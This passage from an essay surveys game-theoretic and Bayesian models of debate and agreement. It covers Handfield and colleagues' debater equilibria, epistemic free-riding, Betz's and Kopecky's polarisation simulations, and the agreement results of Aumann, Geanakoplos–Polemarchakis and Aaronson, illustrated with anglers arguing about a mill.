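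The S+S- debater has no good way to retaliate. If it also switched to S+O+, both debaters would probably get stuck agreeing on something false, which is worse for it than being the only one to use S+S-.

The two debaters' interests also overlap a good deal. Handfield and colleagues measure this overlap by the rank correlation between the debaters' payoffs, leaving out dominated strategies. The correlation is positive throughout, and highest in longer debates and within a narrow range of truth weights that shifts with the length of the debate. If the debate is for an audience, the audience can learn the truth even when the debaters' interests are completely opposed. *Constructive versus Toxic Argumentation in Debates* models two debaters who speak in turn. When their preferences are zero-sum, the audience learns the truth if the second speaker adds information, but learns nothing if the second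 speaker can only obscure what the first revealed.

### A map of the equilibria

Handfield and colleagues repeat the search across many debate lengths and truth weights. Without errors, the results fall into four regions.

| Region | Typical equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Low truth weight, especially in short debates | Exit with Exit |
| High truth weight in short debates | S+S- with S+S- |
| Most other combinations | A bold strategy with a compromising one |
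| A border between the first region and the third | Random mixtures that include conservative strategies |

In the first region, the debaters "agree to disagree", and their expected accuracy stays at 1/2. In the second, S+S- weakly dominates every other strategy, meaning it does at least as well against any partner and better against some. The one-turn figures suggest why this requires both a short debate and a high truth weight. S+S- beats S+O+ on the first turn, but a single refutation is worth having only if *w* exceeds 7.

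Many combinations have several equilibria, so the map depends on a rule for choosing among them. Handfield and colleagues first remove weakly dominated strategies, round by round. If several equilibria remain, they imagine an "epistemic planner" who steers the debaters to the one where they find the most truth. They also try a utilitarian rule, which picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and get broadly similar results.

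Both rules are optimistic. They pass over mutual Exit whenever an equilibrium with real debate survives and does better, but players can end up in a Nash equilibrium even when a better one exists. At *w* = 9.5, two anglers who each expect the other to choose Exit have no reason to stay. This equilibrium is fragile where S+S- weakly dominates, because Red loses nothing by being ready to debate and gains if there is any chance that Blue will be too. At low truth weights that argument fails, and mutual Exit is a sensible prediction.

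The first step of the procedure removes weakly dominated strategies, and the order of removal can affect which strategies are left. Symmetry doesn't prevent this, although Handfield and colleagues set the problem aside because their game is symmetric. Suppose strategies A and B both earn 1 against A and 2 against B. Against C, A earns 1 and B earns 0, while C always earns 0. If we remove C first, A and B become equally good, and two B users can earn 2 each. If we first remove B, which never does better than A and does worse against C, and then remove C, two A users earn 1 each. The order may not matter in the debate model, but it would be worth checking.

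### Errors drive debaters away

When debaters sometimes accept mistaken arguments, Exit covers more of the map. At substantial error rates, it dominates all other strategies across large parts of the map.

A single turn is enough to show the pressure. If S+S- Red faces O+O- Blue, the chance of losing the truth cuts Red's expected gain from 1/8 of a true belief to (1 − α)/8, and raises the expected number of changes from 7/8 to (7 + α)/8. Red should therefore debate only if

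*w* > (7 + α)/(1 − α).

The threshold truth weight rises from 7 without errors to 7.9 at α = 0.1 and 15 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, no truth weight is high enough. Long debates were the better choice without errors but can become the worse one with them. Once errors are possible, an uninterrupted debate between these two debaters leaves them no more accurate on average than Exit would, so every change of mind along the way is wasted.

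Handfield and colleagues find that those who still debate choose more compromising and conservative strategies in equilibrium, especially in longer debates, because a pair that can reach a deadlock stops before it has removed too much.

These results suggest that refusing to debate is more reasonable than people usually think. An angler who won't argue with a neighbour known for bad arguments may value truth as much as anyone. But in the model, refusing is the only way either of them can avoid being misled, because neither can hear an argument and reject it. If the listener could catch most mistakes, the effective error rate would fall and debating would be worthwhile at a lower truth weight.

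### Caring more about truth can lower accuracy

Over most of the map, debaters with a higher truth weight end up with at least as many true beliefs, as one would expect. But in parts of the border region, Handfield and colleagues find that collective accuracy falls as the truth weight rises. This happens at both α = 0 and α = 0.1, and also under the utilitarian rule, so the epistemic planner doesn't cause it.

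In that region, no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium after dominated strategies are removed. Blue's best reply to any Red strategy gives Red a reason to switch, as in rock, paper, scissors. The only equilibria are mixed, meaning that the debaters choose their strategies at random with certain probabilities. A debater will randomise only between options that do equally well on average, since otherwise they would take the better one. Each debater's probabilities must therefore make the other debater indifferent between their options.

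Here is a toy calculation, meant only as an illustration and much simpler than the debate model. Suppose that arguing costs Red 1 and pays *w* if Blue helps, but nothing if Blue doesn't, and that staying silent pays 0. If Blue helps with probability *q*, arguing is worth *qw* − 1 to Red. Red is indifferent when

*q* = 1/*w*.

At *w* = 2, Blue must help half the time. At *w* = 4, Blue must help only a quarter of the time, because Red values the prize more and a smaller chance of it is enough. In equilibrium, then, Blue helps less often when Red cares more about truth.

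The calculation covers only one side. If Blue were willing to help whenever Red argues, Red could argue and Blue could help every time, and neither would need to randomise. For the mixture to be the only equilibrium, Blue has to prefer coasting when Red argues and helping when Red is silent. The toy example also doesn't show that the pair's total accuracy falls, since that depends on what Red does as well. The evidence that it falls comes from the numerical calculation by Handfield and colleagues.

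Game theorists reach a similar conclusion about crime. If offenders and inspectors each try to outguess the other, a harsher penalty doesn't change the amount of crime in equilibrium. It reduces inspections, because fewer are needed to keep offenders indifferent between breaking the law and obeying it. Most people doubt this result at first, with some reason.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a series of games once each. For every game, they found one set of payoffs at which behaviour fitted the equilibrium well and another at which it was far off. One of the games was matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. People came close to the prediction when the payoffs were symmetric. When one outcome paid a player much more, that player went for the large payoff instead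 of choosing each side as often as equilibrium requires. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports systematic departures from mixed equilibria in a variety of matching pennies games that people played more than once. The choices were fitted very well by a model which assumes that people dislike risk, and that they choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

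If debaters behave like these players, someone who starts to care more about truth will argue more, and the paradox will be weaker than the model predicts or may not appear at all. A mixture can also describe a population in which a certain share of people always help and the rest never do, so no individual has to choose at random. The experiments are less direct evidence against this reading, but it needs some process that adjusts the share of helpers as people come to care more about truth, and the debate model doesn't include one.

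### Is changing one's mind a cost?

The dilemmas depend on *d*. If debaters lost nothing by changing their minds, they would care only about being right, and the table's last row suggests that the conflict would disappear. Mutual Exit would still be an equilibrium, but only because every strategy does equally well against a debater who refuses to talk.

Handfield and colleagues argue that reluctance to revise is rational because any revision might make things worse. That is a good reason to worry about accuracy, but the payoff already includes accuracy, in *v*, so subtracting more for each change counts the same risk twice. The risk isn't even unfavourable for debaters who start by guessing, because refuting a false position makes them slightly more accurate on average.

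A better defence is that changing one's mind has disadvantages of other kinds. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) remark in *The Independence Thesis* that a scientist may be biased against switching theories because a switch can take significant intellectual effort and material resources. A laboratory built to test one theory of memory may be little use for testing another. If Blue has already told the council that the mill is blameless, changing position would mean writing to the council again.

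Changes of mind do cause problems like these, but the formula doesn't describe them very closely. Because of Blue's letter, a change of mind about the mill would cause a lot of trouble and one about water temperature almost none, yet the model applies the same penalty to both. A switch that Blue makes privately and reverses ten minutes later might cause no trouble. Some people even enjoy finding out that they were wrong. The model fits best where each opinion supports a similar amount of other work, and where the debaters have to act on their opinions as they go.

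### Free-riding on other people's judgement

Earlier work found free-riding in groups whose members don't argue. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit, 2003) starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each of 101 members has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

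A member who knows this theorem and wants to express a correct opinion does better to copy the majority than to rely on their own judgement. One copier does little harm, but the other members have the same reason to copy. Suppose that members vote aloud in turn. The first two vote as they think. If they agree, the third copies them. If they disagree, the third vote breaks the tie. Everyone after that copies the majority. All 101 votes then contain no more information than the first three, whose majority is right only 65 per cent of the time, so the near-unanimous result looks far better supported than it is. Economists call this an informational cascade.

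List and Pettit point out that this differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because a person benefits from copying only if the others are judging for themselves. Someone who believes that everybody else is copying has no reason to trust the majority and should use their own judgement. The situation is closer to the snowdrift game between S+S- and S+O+, where a person also benefits from free-riding only if the other person does the work.

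List and Pettit also describe a version in which judging independently takes time and effort, as when a large committee has to read every submission for a prize. Each member wants the committee to choose well but would like to skip the reading. Unless a single vote is likely to decide the outcome, each member is better off skipping it whether or not the others read, which comes close to a true prisoner's dilemma. List and Pettit think these conditions are less common than the first set. The effort of reading plays the same part as changes of mind do in the debate model. However, an S+S- partner's arguments can spare a debater some mistaken changes of mind, whereas having more readers doesn't make the reading easier.

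*Epistemic Free Riding* (Dunn 2018) argues that groups will often face situations where each member does best, as far as their own beliefs are concerned, to believe one thing, but the group does worse if they all believe it. According to Sylvan's *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn doubts that List and Pettit had found realistic cases of this. Dunn looks for better ones in experiments on group problem-solving.

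Dunn's problem arises even among people who care only about believing what is true, so it doesn't depend on laziness or a dislike of changing one's mind. That makes it harder to solve than the dilemmas in the debate model, where a high enough truth weight aligns the debaters' interests with the observer's.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also study people who have nothing to gain from each other's errors. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which theory to work on, learn how well the work went, and see their neighbours' results. A method succeeds if the chance of working on the best theory approaches one in the long run. The researchers prove that a method can succeed for a scientist working alone but fail in a group, and that the reverse can also happen.

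In one of their examples, each scientist works mostly on whichever theory has done best so far and tries others at random, less and less often as results accumulate. A scientist working alone tries the others often enough to find the best theory. In a group, results accumulate faster, so everyone stops exploring too early and the whole group can settle on an inferior theory. In another example, each scientist has a favourite theory and tries only that and the current leader. A scientist who does this alone may well settle on an inferior theory. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, each is tested enough to show eventually which is best, and the other scientists learn of the results.

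One of their theorems is more reassuring, because it shows that a group succeeds if every member uses a method that would succeed whatever methods the others use. In the debate model without errors, S+S- comes closest to such a method, since it works for its user in an uninterrupted debate with any partner who doesn't choose Exit. But people who dislike changing their opinions may not choose S+S-.

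Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They reinterpret informational cascades, a standard example, as a problem of epistemic cooperation. A juror who announces an honest minority opinion when copying would be safer looks mistaken if we consider only that juror's chance of being right, but the announcement gives everyone who votes later something to learn from. An S+S- debater helps the partner in a similar way but, unlike the juror, usually ends up with more true beliefs, though only by changing its mind more often.

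## Betz's four strategies and debates in larger groups

Before Handfield and colleagues defined their seventeen strategies, Betz had simulated debates with four: Fortify, Attack, Convert and Undercut. In all four, the speaker argues for a conclusion they already believe. The strategies differ in whose premises the speaker uses and in whether the conclusion must be one the listener rejects.

The examples below use the anglers' starting positions. Red, at 000, denies everything, and Blue, at 011, denies only that the mill discharges waste.

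| Strategy | Premises | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify | The speaker accepts them | The speaker accepts it | Red: "There are as many trout as ever and the water is no warmer, so the mill discharges nothing." |
| Attack | The speaker accepts them | The speaker accepts it and the listener rejects it | Red: "The mill discharges nothing and the water is no warmer, so there are as many trout as ever." |
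| Convert | The listener accepts them | The speaker accepts it | Blue: "You think there are as many trout as ever and the water is no warmer, so the mill discharges nothing." |
| Undercut | The listener accepts them | The speaker accepts it and the listener rejects it | Blue: "You think the mill discharges nothing and the water is no warmer, so you should accept that there are fewer trout." |

Handfield and colleagues match Fortify to S+S+ and Convert to O+S+. Attack is Fortify limited to conclusions the listener rejects, and Undercut is Convert with the same limit. Because of this limit, Attack and Undercut have no exact counterparts among the seventeen strategies.

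Only the last example changes anyone's mind. An Undercut argument always refutes the listener, who accepts its premises and rejects its conclusion. It therefore also counts as an O+O- argument, one of the two bold kinds. But an Undercut speaker has to stop once the listener agrees with them about everything, because there is no longer a conclusion that one accepts and the other rejects, whereas an O+O- speaker can go on criticising. Despite its name, Attack is much weaker than Undercut, because it refutes the listener only if they happen to share all the speaker's premises.

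### When a strategy runs out of arguments

The rules of debate also differ. Handfield and colleagues list three changes they made.

| | Betz's simulations | Two-debater model |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Debaters take strict turns | A random draw decides each time |
| No argument left under the strategy | The debater argues at random | The debater passes |
| When the debate stops | When few enough positions remain tenable | By chance after each turn, or at a deadlock |

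The first change is mostly a convenience, because a Markov chain for strict turns would need twice as many states to record whose turn it is. The second has larger effects. If two S+O- debaters were stuck at 000 and 111, with no other position tenable, and could argue at random, one would eventually refute 000, and both would then hold the true position, 111. A random argument against 011 would also make two O+S+ debaters who had agreed on it abandon it, and both would move to 111 if 001 and 010 were already ruled out.

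Random arguments thus make up for the weaknesses of debaters' own strategies. This is realistic if people who have run out of ways to defend an opinion start raising points of no particular benefit to their own side, but not if they simply stop talking.

### How far a debate has progressed

The third change replaces a measure called inferential density, which tracks how much the arguments have ruled out. If *T* positions are still tenable in a debate about *n* propositions,

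density = (*n* − log₂ *T*)/*n*.

Density is 0 before anyone speaks and 1 when a single position remains. Because the scale is logarithmic, each halving of the number of tenable positions raises density by the same amount. With 20 propositions, the scale looks like this:

| Density | Tenable positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.2 | 65,536 |
| 0.4 | 4,096 |
| 0.6 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4 |
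| 1 | 1 |

In a debate with more than a million possible positions, a density of 0.8 means that the arguments have ruled out all but 16. In a debate about three propositions, the density is never exactly 0.8. It is 0.67 when two positions are tenable and 1 when only one is, so a debate that had to reach 0.8 would continue until only one position was left.

High density doesn't mean that the debaters have learned much. The S+O- debaters stuck at 000 and 111 reach a density of 0.67 without either correcting a belief. Two S+S- debaters who start at the truth have a density of 0 and nothing left to learn.

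### Islands of opinion

In Betz's simplest simulations, debaters argue at random and move to the nearest tenable position when refuted. Betz initially hypothesized that their agreement at any stage depends on how much they agreed at the outset and how dense the debate has become. Both matter, but so does the arrangement of the tenable positions.

We can picture this by drawing a line between any two tenable positions that differ on only one proposition. At first the lines connect all the positions, but as arguments remove some, the rest may split into islands with no lines between them. For example, the deadlock between two S+S+ anglers left 000, 011, 101, 110 and 111 tenable. Red's position, 000, is an island because it has no tenable neighbour. The other four form a second island, since 011, 101 and 110 are each one step from 111.

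A refuted debater moves to a neighbouring position if one is tenable, and so stays on the same island. Two debaters on the same island come closer together as it shrinks, but debaters on different islands can keep making small changes without approaching each other.

Some of the simulated debates broke up in this way and others stayed compact. To compare them, Betz took pairs of debaters who agreed on more than 80 per cent of the propositions at a density of 0.4, with 78 such pairs in the fragmented debates and 76 in the compact ones. The pairs' average agreement fell at first in both kinds of debate. In the fragmented debates it began to rise at a density of about 0.6 and was well above 95 per cent by 0.8. In the compact debates it rose slowly and did not catch up until a density of at least 0.9.

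A fragmented debate can help agreement among people who already think alike. Agreement falls early on because debaters who are refuted together often move to different positions. About 2.5 per cent of the simulated debaters started in full agreement with another debater, and the first few arguments ended many of these agreements.

### Fifty debaters

Kopecky tested the four strategies in simulated groups of 50 agents debating 20 propositions, with no position designated as the truth. On each turn, the program draws a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker constructs an argument with two or three premises to suit the listener, but everyone hears it, and any agent whose position it rules out moves to the nearest tenable one.

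All 50 agents in a run use the same strategy. Each of the four strategies had 1,000 runs, as did a fifth called Any, in which agents picked one of the four at random each time they spoke. Each run stopped once density reached 0.8.

Kopecky wanted to know whether argument alone can polarise a group. Dispersion, one measure of polarisation, is the standard deviation of the distances between pairs of agents. It rose under every strategy, most under Attack and least under Convert.

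A second measure, group divergence, uses an algorithm to sort the agents into groups with similar opinions. It then compares each agent's average distance to members of its own group with its average distance to everyone else. The result is 1 if the agents form two internally unanimous groups that disagree on everything, and near 0 if agents are hardly further from outsiders than from their own group.

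| Strategy | Average divergence | Lowest tenth of runs | Highest tenth of runs | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 126 |
| Fortify | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 131 |
| Any | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 92 |
| Undercut | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 91 |
| Convert | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 110 |

The strategies that start from the speaker's own premises, Attack and Fortify, polarised the groups more than the two that start from the listener's. The difference is mainly in how many runs ended with little polarisation. Divergence ended below 0.2 in 16 per cent of Convert runs, compared with 0.8 per cent of Attack runs. The most polarised tenth of runs looks much the same whatever the strategy, so Convert makes a split less likely but doesn't rule one out.

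The pattern held when Kopecky varied the setup. With 20 agents and 10 propositions, average divergence rose to 0.52 for Attack and barely changed for Convert, at 0.30. Allowing up to four premises lowered divergence slightly, to 0.39 for Attack and 0.27 for Convert. Opinions within each group also became more alike as density rose, with little difference between strategies.

The comparison is between debates of equal density, which can differ in length. If every argument ruled out its proportional share of the remaining positions (one eighth with two premises, one sixteenth with three), a run would need about 112 turns to reach a density of 0.8. Convert runs took almost exactly that many, Undercut runs took fewer, and Attack and Fortify runs took more. People with limited time might care more about where they stand after 90 arguments than at a density of 0.8, and comparing debates of equal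 length could give somewhat different results.

### Starting from two opposed camps

In another experiment, Kopecky split the group into two camps of 25 agents. One camp accepted the first ten propositions and rejected the rest, and the other held the opposite opinions. Convert and Undercut quickly reduced the split, but under Attack and Fortify it stayed at its maximum throughout.

The rules guarantee the second result. If a speaker argues from premises that their own camp accepts to a conclusion that it also accepts, members of that camp don't have to change their opinions, and neither do members of the other camp, because they reject every premise. The next speaker is in the same situation, so no agent ever changes an opinion.

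Starting from the listener's premises has the opposite effect. If the speaker and the listener come from different camps, the listener's whole camp accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, so a single argument refutes all 25 members' positions. Each member must change one opinion, and since the camps disagreed about everything, any change gives that member something in common with the other side. The members don't all change the same opinion, so they no longer all agree with each other. The first speaker and listener come from different camps about half the time under Convert, and always under Undercut, where the speaker needs a disagreement to argue about and members of the same camp have none.

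A complete split is an extreme case, though. If the camps shared ten of their 20 opinions, a two-premise Attack argument would use only shared premises about 24 per cent of the time, and would then refute the entire other camp. With three premises, the chance would be about 11 per cent. So the experiment is weak evidence that people who argue from their own premises can never reduce a division. They need some shared opinions to do so, and the chance that an argument will use only shared premises falls quickly as the number of shared opinions falls.

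### Polarisation, disagreement and truth

A group can disagree a lot without being polarised. Agreement in a group is the average agreement over all pairs of members. Suppose four anglers debate the usual three propositions, and compare two ways their opinions might be arranged.

| | Two camps | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 000, 000, 111, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Average agreement | 1/3 | 1/3 |
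| Standard deviation of distances, as a share of the maximum distance | 0.47 | 0 |
| Average accuracy, if the truth is 111 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first group, each angler agrees with one other angler on every proposition and disagrees with the other two on every proposition. In the second, every pair agrees on exactly one proposition, so there are no opposing sides. Average agreement is the same in both groups, and we can tell them apart only by measuring how the disagreements cluster.

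The last row gives the same accuracy for both. If all four anglers adopted 000, agreement would be perfect, polarisation would disappear, and accuracy would fall to zero. Kopecky's results concern only how the opinions relate to one another, so they can't show whether Convert leads a group to more accurate opinions than Attack does.

Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) give a similar warning, using a different model in which group members argue about which option would benefit them. Some groups consist of "advocates", who argue for whatever they think is best for themselves. Others consist of "diplomats", who switch to their second choice if their first is the one their partner expects to benefit from least. Whether a group reaches consensus depends on its style of argument and its members' initial preferences. But a group with limited information can reach a consensus that would turn into fundamental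 disagreement if its members knew everything relevant.

Kopecky measures issue polarisation, which concerns what people believe, and not social polarisation, in which people come to see one another as threats. Kopecky cites Mason's finding that in the United States social polarisation is more pronounced than issue polarisation, so people who agree on many things may still be bitterly divided. The simulated agents have no feelings about each other, so the results don't show whether arguing from someone else's premises would make that person like the speaker more.

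Kopecky's dissertation shows that polarised groups have one advantage in voting. Suppose that three anglers hold 100, 111 and 010, and that all of them have accepted the argument that rules out 110. If they vote on each proposition separately, two of the three accept the mill, two accept the fall in trout, and two reject the warmer water. The majority opinion is therefore 110, which they all know to be wrong. In simulations, such results were strongly associated with the group's diversity of opinion but not with its polarisation. When a group consists of two unanimous camps of different sizes, the vote returns the larger camp's position, which is tenable because its members hold it.

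### Can rational people polarise?

In *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation* (2024), a chapter of the dissertation, Kopecky argues that division in a group doesn't prove that somebody has reasoned badly, because argument alone can divide a group. The agents meet two common philosophical standards of rational belief. Their opinions are consistent with each other and with every argument so far, and they respond to each new argument instead of ignoring the inconvenient ones. Groups still polarise when everyone argues from their own premises, but they depolarise when everyone argues from other people's premises.

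Other models had produced polarisation from the exchange of arguments, but they needed further assumptions. Kopecky points out that in two of them, by Mäs and Flache and by Banisch and Olbrich, agents polarise only if they prefer to talk to those who think like them. Kopecky's agents choose their partners at random and ignore who is speaking.

The dissertation reports the largest effect for agents who keep fortifying their own beliefs, but in the 2022 simulations Attack had a slightly larger effect than Fortify. The difference is minor, since every Attack argument is also a Fortify argument. Very few of the 2022 runs ended in two clearly separate camps. Kopecky considers this a strength of the model, because if argument alone produced extreme polarisation, it would leave no role for other causes.

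Kopecky has shown that a group can polarise even if everyone responds well to the arguments they hear, but not that it would polarise if everyone also chose well which arguments to make. How much this excuses real people depends on what we expect of a rational debater. Kopecky's agents respond faultlessly to arguments, but they choose which arguments to make by a fixed rule. That rule can have an agent only ever look for support for its own opinions, which many people would call a failing in someone who wants to know the truth. The two-debater model gives them some support, since two S+S+ debaters do hardly better than if they had said nothing.

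### What carries over to two debaters

Part of this pattern also holds in pairs, where starting from the other side's premises is again the better way to settle a disagreement. Two O+S+ debaters always end up agreeing if nothing interrupts them, while two S+S+ debaters stay about as far apart as they began.

The size of the effect may differ in a larger group, because most of the people an argument affects there are bystanders. Suppose that 50 agents hold random positions on 20 propositions and one of them makes an opening argument with two premises. Each bystander has a 1/8 chance of accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion. The speaker's choice among the four strategies changes this chance only for the listener.

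| Strategy | Chance of refuting the listener | Expected number of agents refuted in a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | 1/8 | 6.1 |
| Attack | 1/4 | 6.3 |
| Convert | 1/2 | 6.5 |
| Undercut | 1 | 7.0 |

An Undercut argument is eight times as likely as a Fortify argument to refute the listener, but at the start it refutes only about 14 per cent more people in the group. The gap widens later, and Kopecky found that Undercut made agents change position considerably more often than the other strategies. Still, Fortify arguments change other people's minds from the first turn in a large group, although they have almost no effect in a debate between two people.

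Polarisation has no counterpart in a pair. Two debaters have only one distance between them, so there is no variation among distances, and they can't form camps. We can only measure how much they disagree.

The simulations also don't cover mixed pairs, because everyone in a run shares one strategy. Even under Any, the agents all follow the same rule and only vary it from turn to turn. So we can't tell what would happen if half the group fortified and the other half tried to convert, or whether an agent surrounded by converters would do better to fortify. Those are the important cases in the two-debater model, since many of its equilibria pair a bold debater with a compromising one.

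The bold strategies are also missing. Speakers using Betz's four strategies never argue for a conclusion they reject, which rules out S+S- and allows O+O- only in the limited form of Undercut. It would be useful to add an experiment in which 50 people all criticise their own positions aloud. Each argument would refute the speaker's position and, at the start, those of about six others.

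## When debaters exchange evidence instead of refutations

In the models described so far, an argument can only rule out combinations of opinions. People also argue by reporting what they have seen, such as a thermometer reading or a count of trout. Such a report can make a claim more or less probable without ruling anything out. Theorists who study such exchanges also ask whether talking makes people more accurate and makes them agree, but some of their answers differ.

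### Refutation and positive evidence

Handfield and colleagues compare their model with Karl Popper's account of science. One black swan can disprove the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Similarly, they argue, debaters can show that a combination of opinions is false but can't prove by argument alone that any position is true.

White swans are still evidence that all swans are white. Suppose you consider two hypotheses equally likely: that all swans are white, and that one in ten is black. After seeing 20 random swans, all of them white, you should give the first hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 89 per cent. Handfield and colleagues accept that science often relies on positive evidence like this. Their argument for changing one's mind as little as possible depends on debaters not having such evidence.

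The contrast is weaker in their own model than in Popper's example. The debaters have a finite list of positions, one of which is true, so ruling out all the others would prove it. Refutations also change probabilities before then. Suppose Blue considers all eight positions equally likely to be true, and an argument then rules out 011. The mill discharges waste in four of the remaining seven positions, there are fewer trout in three, and the water is warmer in three. Blue's best guess is now 100, the opposite of the refuted position. Reversing all three opinions gives Blue 12/7 true beliefs on average, compared with 10/7 for moving to the nearest tenable position.

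This works only because Blue started from random opinions. Someone with good reasons for 011 would usually do better to stay close to it.

The random start also means that one debater's opinion gives the other no evidence. Red's denial that the water is warmer gives Blue no reason to doubt that it is. If Red had been measuring the temperature, the denial would itself be evidence, even if Red never mentioned the measurements. The best-known theorem about exchanging evidence depends on opinions being evidence in this way.

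### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem concerns Bayesians, people who assign probabilities to claims and revise them by the rules of probability when they learn something. A prior is the probability someone assigns before making private observations, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterward. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

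Common knowledge is a strong requirement. Both people must know the two posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people achieve common knowledge if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other.

One of Aumann's examples is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Red sees one toss land heads and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. Blue sees a different toss land tails and says 1/3. When they compare estimates, each can work out what the other saw, so both move to 1/2. They get there by combining the evidence from the two tosses, not by averaging their estimates. If both had seen heads, both would have started at 2/3 and moved to 3/4.

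The proof assumes it is common knowledge that Red's posterior is *r* and Blue's is *b*. Red's private information divides the possibilities left open by their common knowledge into groups. Red's posterior must be *r* in every group, since otherwise *r* would not be common knowledge, so the probability of the event across all the groups together is also *r*. The same reasoning applied to Blue's information gives *b*. Both numbers are the probability of the same event, given the same possibilities and the same prior, so they are equal.

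The common prior is the theorem's most disputed assumption. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann admits that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. But they may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, which the theorem excludes.

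*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) takes the argument for common priors further. Suppose Red trusts mills more than Blue does because Red's parents worked in one. We can treat that childhood as part of Red's evidence and go back to a time before it, when the two had the same prior. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to genetic differences, and asks how confident you should be in an opinion if different genes would have given you the opposite one. This is a good reason to be less sure of oneself, but it doesn't show that real people ever had a common prior.

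### Agreeing step by step

Aumann's theorem describes people whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed how people can make their posteriors common knowledge by taking turns stating their current estimates. After each statement, the listener discards every possibility in which the speaker would have given a different number, then states a revised estimate. If each person's information can take only finitely many forms, they must eventually agree.

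An example Aumann uses to distinguish knowledge from common knowledge also shows how the process works. In a version with four cards, numbered 1 to 4, someone draws a card at random, and the question is whether its number is either 1 or 4. Red learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Blue learns only whether it is the 4. The card drawn is the 1.

Red's estimate is 1/2, because one of the two low cards would make the answer yes. Blue's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate before either speaks, but they still disagree. Their estimates are not common knowledge, because Blue thinks the card might be the 3, and if it were, Red would not know whether Blue had seen the 4.

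| Turn | Speaker | Estimate | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/2 | Nothing, since Red would say this with any card |
| 2 | Blue | 1/3 | The card isn't the 4 |
| 3 | Red | 1/2 | The card isn't the 3, or Red would now say 0 |
| 4 | Blue | 1/2 | Nothing new |

Red gives the same number twice, but Blue learns something only the second time. Red already knew that the card wasn't the 4, but Blue's statement mattered because it let Blue interpret Red's reply.

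Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds, which looks like stubbornness, and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proved that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior, unless someone claims certainty and the other person doesn't immediately agree. In one of its examples, two people each say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. People's stated estimates alone are therefore poor evidence that they were being unreasonable.

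Real people would find this process very hard, because different evidence can lead to the same estimate. In Aumann's coin example, someone who has seen one head says 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A reviewer of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the online forum LessWrong points out that a person trying to follow the process is likely to get stuck, unable to work out what the other's new estimate implies. The reviewer concludes that people usually have to share their actual observations and analysis.

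### How much talk agreement needs

Aaronson proved that the length of conversation needed to reach agreement doesn't explain why honest, rational people disagree. He initially thought it could, because two people who know a great deal might be expected to need a very long conversation.

Let *ε* be the largest gap between the two estimates that we are willing to call agreement, and let *p* be the chance we accept of not achieving it. Aaronson showed that people who take turns stating their estimates need at most

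1/(*pε*²)

messages. To come within 1/4 of each other with a probability of at least 3/4, they need no more than 64. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 0.9, the limit is 1,000. The limit is the same whether each person knows one relevant fact or a million.

The proof tracks the average of a person's squared estimate over all the situations they might be in. This average is larger for a well-informed person, because their estimates are near 1 in some situations and near 0 in others, while someone who knows nothing gives the same estimate in all of them. As long as the two people's estimates have at least probability *p* of differing by more than *ε*, each message leaves the listener's average more than *pε*² above the speaker's, and then they swap roles. The average can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(*pε*²) times.

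When the average square rises, the expected squared error falls by the same amount. So as long as the two disagree, their conversation is informative and they become more accurate on average. Once they agree, the proof no longer guarantees any improvement.

Each person only needs to say whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation so far, and the number of messages needed still grows in proportion to 1/(*pε*²). Working out what the messages imply is harder. Aaronson describes a way for people with limited computing power to imitate the process, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/*ε*⁶, which makes it impractical.

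The probability of success also depends on the shared prior being right. If both people initially considered the truth extremely unlikely, they may talk for much longer.

Suppose Bob gives a 5 per cent chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90 per cent. By Aaronson's reasoning, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, whereas an ordinary opponent might only hope to bring him up to 10 or 15 per cent. His estimate could be higher or lower than 90 per cent, depending on what else he knows, but if she expected it to be lower on average, she would already have a reason to lower her own.

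### Two coins

Aaronson's result is only about agreement, and two people can agree perfectly without learning anything from each other. Suppose Red and Blue each see the result of a separate fair coin flip, and someone asks them how likely it is that the two results differ. Red sees heads. Blue's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so Red says 1/2. Blue says 1/2 for the same reason.

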